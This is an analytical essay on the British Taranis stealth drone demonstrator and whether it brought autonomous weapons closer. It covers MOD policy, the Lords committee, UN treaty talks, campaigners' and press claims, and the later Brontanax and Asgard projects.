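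The MOD had withdrawn its 2017 doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, by April 2023. The withdrawal notice names a broader publication, *UK Air Power*, as the replacement. That month, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, the researcher Tom Watts urged a new Lords committee to keep "higher level intent" out of any future definition. Watts also noted that the November 2022 update of *UK Air Power* still contained the promise that Britain had "no intention" of developing armed autonomous aircraft.

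The committee on AI in weapon systems reported on 1 December 2023 that without a working definition of autonomous weapons, Britain would struggle to make meaningful policy or take a full part in international talks. It proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification or engagement. An armed drone that worked as Taranis did in the trials would probably be partially autonomous. It would be fully autonomous if it could attack without an operator's approval.

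The government refused to adopt an official definition in February 2024, in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). Its main worry, previously that the word was confusing, was now that campaigners would treat any definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, while Russia was at war in Ukraine and potential adversaries were unlikely to show the same restraint. It also objected that a ban could cover systems "because of underlying system potential", even if their users prevented them from acting autonomously. An attack drone with Taranis's software and a compulsory approval step could be such a system. The objection is reasonable if the approval step is secure, but much less so if an operator can switch it off.

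In its reply, the government also committed itself to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" over a system's whole life, including testing, training and the setting of limits, as well as decisions during an attack. A battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city. This approach is more realistic than applying one rule to every weapon, and it takes into account that a badly tested system can be out of control even when a person presses the button. But it is looser than Astor's 2014 description, in which a person assessed every target and authorised every release. The government also agreed that personnel needed proper training before they "operate or are given operational command of" autonomous weapons, so it evidently thought Britain might use them.

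Peers were still unsure what the policy was when they debated it on 19 April 2024. One peer understood that the government now used NATO's definition of "autonomous", but complained that its key terms were unclear and that members had to make "a series of inferential leaps" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* reported that the government remained reluctant to adopt a working definition or commit to new international legal instruments.

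Support for a treaty has since grown at the UN talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum Burt had favoured in 2013. An expert group there has been drafting elements of a possible agreement by consensus. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By November 2026 the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 countries in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026) reported on 22 November that 13 years of talks had still produced no such rules. In 2024 the British government held that existing law was enough, and it is unclear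 whether its position has changed since.

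## Whether Taranis was a step towards autonomous weapons

BAE and the MOD said that a person had to approve every attack Taranis simulated. Campaigners still saw the aircraft as a step towards autonomous weapons. They argued that Taranis could already find targets and plan attacks by itself, and that it waited for a person's approval only because policy required it. Because governments can change their policies, they argued, the project had brought autonomous weapons closer even if nobody involved wanted them.

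Taranis could search for targets, and engineers might have been able to alter its software so that it attacked without approval, but neither point shows that the MOD planned to allow such attacks. Some newspapers and campaigners described abilities that engineers might add as if the aircraft already had them, while the MOD tended to answer questions about the aircraft's abilities with statements about what it intended.

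### Warnings from 2013 to 2015

Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, examined "lethal autonomous robotics" in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). The term meant weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Taranis did not meet that definition. Heyns wrote that it could search for, identify and locate enemies by itself but "can only engage with a target when authorized by mission command". His source was BAE's own product page, so this is not independent evidence. He also listed Taranis among systems "currently in use", although its first flight was still four months away.

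Heyns added that Taranis could "defend itself against enemy aircraft". If he meant that it could shoot at them without permission, this would have been a serious exception to the approval rule, but he may only have meant that it could evade them. BAE's accounts of the flights describe the aircraft avoiding missile sites, not fighting other aircraft.

Heyns was not reassured when governments that could build autonomous weapons said they had no plans to use them. He noted that armed forces had at first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, and had ruled out attacks because they feared the consequences. When a technology offers an advantage over an enemy, he wrote, "initial intentions are often cast aside". He added that the change could also happen in steps too small for anyone to notice, and that by the time the risks were clear, vested interests might prevent governments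 from controlling the technology.

These examples show that military policy can change, but not how often it does. Heyns also cited weapons that many states had agreed to give up, including anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But those states had signed treaties, which supports his view that statements of intention are not enough.

Heyns asked every country to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until there was an international agreement on them. Taranis needed approval to attack, so it fell outside the definition, and a moratorium worded this way would probably have let its trials go ahead. The Human Rights Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported in *Report on outreach on the UN report on ‘lethal autonomous robotics’* (2013) that Britain was the only state that openly opposed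 a ban. This opposition left British restraint dependent on existing law and the government's own policy, though it did not mean that Britain wanted such weapons.

When BAE and the MOD released the first film of Taranis in flight, Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems joins the drones PR push with media briefing on Taranis* (2014) called the aircraft "undeniably one more step towards autonomous weaponry". It acknowledged that BAE and the MOD insisted on keeping a person in the loop. Its main evidence was that Taranis could take off, fly a mission and land by itself, which does not show who would choose the targets. Chris Cole, the group's director, compared stealthy autonomous drones to the "first strike" nuclear weapons of the Cold War and said they made the world more dangerous. This argument about escalation would apply equally to a stealth drone that never fired without a person's approval.

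BAE and the MOD responded to such worries in Owen's article for the Independent. A BAE spokesperson said that "humans would be able to programme these aircraft however they wanted", but that a controller would monitor the aircraft at all times and could force it to land. The spokesperson thus partly conceded the campaigners' point, because the limits would depend on programming. A controller who can step in is also a weaker safeguard than one who has to approve each attack. Air Vice-Marshal Sue Gray, the MOD's director of combat air, said that Taranis "cannot make up its own missions". But an autonomous weapon does not have to, because its commanders can give it a search area and a type of target.

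Owen also reported the designers' boast that Taranis could destroy targets without human intervention. The boast went beyond the evidence, since in BAE's descriptions of the mission a person had to approve any attack. Owen noted in the same article that the aircraft had no working weapons bay.

Heather Roff, a professor of international ethics at the University of Denver, made a more specific criticism in Business Insider's *This drone is one of the most secretive weapons in the world* (2015). Roff said it was often unclear where the human came into the decision to fire an intelligent weapon. The weapon might send its operator information that left out, for example, a school near the target. Roff expected people to move further from the decision as militaries built more weapons like Taranis, and thought this could set a precedent for weapons that fire on their own.

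The worry about the school applies even if the rules never change and the drone always needs approval. It also fits what is known of the trials, in which the mission commander may have had only a single image to judge by. David Coates, a BAE spokesperson, replied that Taranis was a demonstrator and that the company's systems would always have to comply with the law and the rules of engagement, including "having a human in the loop before selecting targets or deploying weapons". He did not say what that human would be able to see.

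Business Insider also wrote that a 2013 UN report had described the development of Taranis as "shrouded in secrecy". In the report, Heyns used those words about lethal autonomous robots in general.

### The June 2016 briefing

In June 2016 BAE briefed selected journalists about its military drones. Clive Marrison, the company's Taranis programme manager, told the Daily Express it was "highly likely" that Britain's rules of engagement would still require a human to make targeting decisions, but added that "the Rules of Engagement could change". The Express published John Ingham's report on 9 June under a headline about a test plane that could "seek and destroy heavily defended targets". The next day the Times published James Dean's report, headlined "RAF drone could strike without human sanction". According to Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting*, the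 Times reported that BAE was working on the basis that "an autonomous strike capability could be required in the future".

The Ministry of Defence replied on 10 June in *Defence in the Media* (2016), its daily blog on press coverage. According to the blog's summary, the Sun, the Times and the Express claimed that the RAF's "new artificially intelligent drone" would be able to attack targets of its own accord, and would have this ability in case the rules changed. If that summary is fair, the papers had gone well beyond Marrison's words. Marrison had said that such a capability "could be required", not that a drone would have it. Nor was the RAF getting Taranis, which was a demonstrator that had already finished its third round of flights.

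The MOD replied that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing or acquiring them", and that British weapons would always be under human control. The word "acquiring" went further than the promises of 2013 because it also covered weapons that Britain might buy. But the MOD did not say whether Taranis could have attacked without approval, or whether BAE was developing that ability for another aircraft. UK Defence Journal repeated the denial and noted that British rules did not permit drones to attack without human approval. Marrison had already said this and added that the rules could change, so the journal did not answer his point.

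Marrison's remark is good evidence that the manager of the Taranis programme thought a government might one day drop the requirement for human approval. Together with the line in the Times, it suggests that BAE was preparing for that possibility. It does not show that Taranis could attack without approval, that BAE had written software to let it do so, or that the MOD had asked for it.

The remark also makes the change sound simpler than it would have been. Because the rules of engagement are confidential, the government could have altered them without the public knowing. But the MOD had also said that autonomous target selection would go against its policy, and ministers had made promises to Parliament. Although the government could have dropped both the policy and the promises fairly easily, the law of armed conflict would still have applied. As Heyns pointed out, a 1977 protocol to the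 Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be legal.

### The inference in *Off the Leash*

In November 2018 Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK (not the minister Alistair Burt) used Taranis as a case study in *Off the Leash*. Burt wrote that the aircraft "appears to have the capacity to identify and attack targets autonomously", citing Marrison's interview and the report in the Times. Burt also included Marrison's view that the rules were "highly likely" to stay the same. But neither source shows that Taranis had this capacity, because Marrison was talking about what the rules might one day allow, and the Times report was about what a customer might one day require. If anything, planning for a future requirement suggests that BAE had not yet met it.

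It is unclear whether the line in the Times was about Taranis. Burt wrote that "the project" was proceeding on that basis. Drone Wars UK's earlier article attributed the plan to BAE and said its work was for "future armed drones".

Burt had some other evidence. The MOD had called Taranis "fully autonomous", and Lord Drayson, a former defence procurement minister, had said in the Guardian in 2010, before the aircraft had flown, that it would have "almost no need for operator input". Both descriptions are too general to show that it could fire without approval. The MOD's 2011 doctrine note would have been better evidence, because the ministry wrote there that removing the approval step from a similar drone would be a small technical change. But that supports only the claim that engineers could have modified Taranis to fire without approval.

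The claim became firmer as Drone Wars UK repeated it. *Lethal and autonomous* (Burt, 2019), an article based on the 2018 study, described Taranis as "reportedly able to identify and attack targets autonomously" and did not mention Marrison or the caveat. Drone Wars UK's *The iWars Survey* named Taranis as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon, which it defined as a system that can track, identify and attack targets without further human intervention. This description contradicts BAE's and the MOD's accounts of the trials, and the demonstrator was not armed.

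Some of the press coverage of *Off the Leash* was also too strong. The Independent's *UK government developing flying 'killer robots', investigation reveals* carried a picture of Taranis. Burt had found that the MOD was funding research that could contribute to such weapons, including software for managing swarms of drones. That is a reasonable concern, but it is different from building the weapons. The Register's *Yikes. UK military looking into building 'fully autonomous' killer drone tech* repeated that the rules of engagement "could change" but left out that Marrison thought they probably would not. It also wrongly called the rules laws.

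An MOD spokesman told the Register that the ministry did not intend to develop weapons "that operate entirely without human input", and that its weapons would always be under human control. A weapon would meet the first commitment even if a person only drew its search box before take-off, because it would not be operating "entirely" without human input.

### How much closer Taranis brought autonomous weapons

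The campaigners' argument does not depend on Taranis having been able to attack by itself. The aircraft combined navigation, searching, target detection and attack planning. In December 2015 Nigel Whitehead of BAE told defence officials that the programme had fully demonstrated the mission expected of an unmanned combat aircraft, as AIN (2015) reported. Anyone who wanted to build an autonomous attack drone could learn a lot from the programme. Public money also paid for half of the more than £200 million spent on Taranis, according to a February 2018 FOI response from the MOD that Burt cites.

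Taranis probably made it easier for Britain to build an autonomous attack drone. It is hard to say how much easier, because the hardest part is getting the drone to recognise lawful targets reliably, and BAE published no error rates.

There is less evidence that Taranis made Britain more likely to build an autonomous weapon. The MOD kept repeating its promises after the trials and did not order a combat version of the aircraft. The argument that Taranis was a step towards autonomous weapons may also be too broad, because nearly every advance in sensors or route planning would help somebody build one, including advances that help a human pilot avoid hitting the wrong building.

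Taranis was more worrying than an ordinary advance in sensors because its successors were meant to fly deep in enemy territory, where it is hardest to ask for permission by radio. Heyns had named broken communication links as one reason states would want weapons that could carry on without their operators. A commander who was losing a war might well be tempted to drop the approval step.

But the trials also offered some hope of keeping human approval. Taranis sent images to the ground and waited for a reply, and Business Insider listed its ability to stay in contact with its operator while evading detection among its most sophisticated features. If a stealth drone can contact its operator without being detected, its commanders have less reason to let it act without permission. BAE has not published evidence that Taranis could have stayed in contact undetected while an enemy was trying to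 jam it.

### Brontanax and other current projects

Taranis was originally meant to contribute to an Anglo-French combat drone. In July 2014, Britain and France signed an agreement on a £120 million study, which both Taranis and the French-led Neuron would "inform", according to Drone Wars UK's *Drone Wars at Ten #3*. By the end of 2015, a senior participant had told AIN that national restrictions on sharing sensitive technology applied to the study, which evidently limited its scope. France later turned to Germany as its main partner, and the joint drone was not built.

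BAE unveiled a new combat drone, Brontanax, at the Farnborough Airshow in July 2026. Like Taranis, it is about the size of a Hawk jet, and BAE built it in secret at Warton. But Brontanax is meant to lead to an aircraft for service. BAE is offering it for the RAF's new Storm Fighter programme as a "loyal wingman", a drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. The RAF plans to fly it in 2027 and to have an operational drone of this kind around the end of the decade, according to Janes (2026).

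TWZ's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK’s Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) reports that Brontanax's planned roles include precision strike and air-to-air combat, and that its internal bay can hold any weapon the RAF now uses. A Typhoon pilot or a mission commander on the ground can control it. BAE gave no details of the autonomy system or of how much the aircraft could do without human control. TWZ mentions Taranis as part of BAE's long experience with stealthy drones, but there is no public evidence that Brontanax uses Taranis's targeting software.

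Inside Unmanned Systems' *BAE Bets on Sovereignty, Unveils Brontanax Loyal Wingman to British Military* reports that Brontanax has "goal-based autonomy", which presumably means that a person sets an objective and the software works out how to achieve it. The phrase doesn't specify whether a person would have to approve each target. BAE said publicly that Taranis's mission commander had to authorise every simulated attack. A similar statement about Brontanax would be useful, because it is supposed to lead to an armed aircraft and its controller may be busy flying a fighter.

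The MOD has become less willing to discuss military AI. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* introduces a list of 26 MOD programmes that use AI for warfare. The ministry refused to give the group or the national media any details of three RAF programmes on the list, called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. No public information connects them to Taranis or Brontanax, and it is unclear from their names whether they relate to choosing targets.

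Drone Wars UK's *Challenging increased secrecy around Britain’s military programmes* describes these refusals as part of a wider change. The MOD stopped releasing statistics that it had given the group for more than a decade, arguing that Britain was now in "a pre-war situation" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. When Drone Wars UK took the matter to the Information Tribunal, it emerged that the MOD had told the Information Commissioner that none of its disclosures to the group had ever caused harm. That case was about Britain's Reaper drones, not Taranis, as was Cole's earlier case about where the Reapers were based.

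An MOD witness told the tribunal that public oversight should happen "behind closed doors", with selected MPs. Drone Wars UK considers this a step backwards. The group has a good case on the statistics, which had been public for years without causing harm. Closed scrutiny makes more sense for questions such as whether an operator can switch off a drone's approval step, since the answer may involve secret software. MPs who had seen the evidence could at least tell the public whether the ministry's assurances were true.

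The argument over changeable rules has also come up with Asgard, a British Army project that uses AI to help find and strike targets. Asgard currently keeps a human in the loop, but Drone Wars UK's *Drone footage shows ‘manifestly unlawful’ US strike on civilians* quotes an i Paper report that the system is "technically capable of running without human oversight". Insiders did not rule out letting it run that way if ethical and legal considerations changed. This is stronger evidence than Marrison's remark because it concerns what the system can already do.
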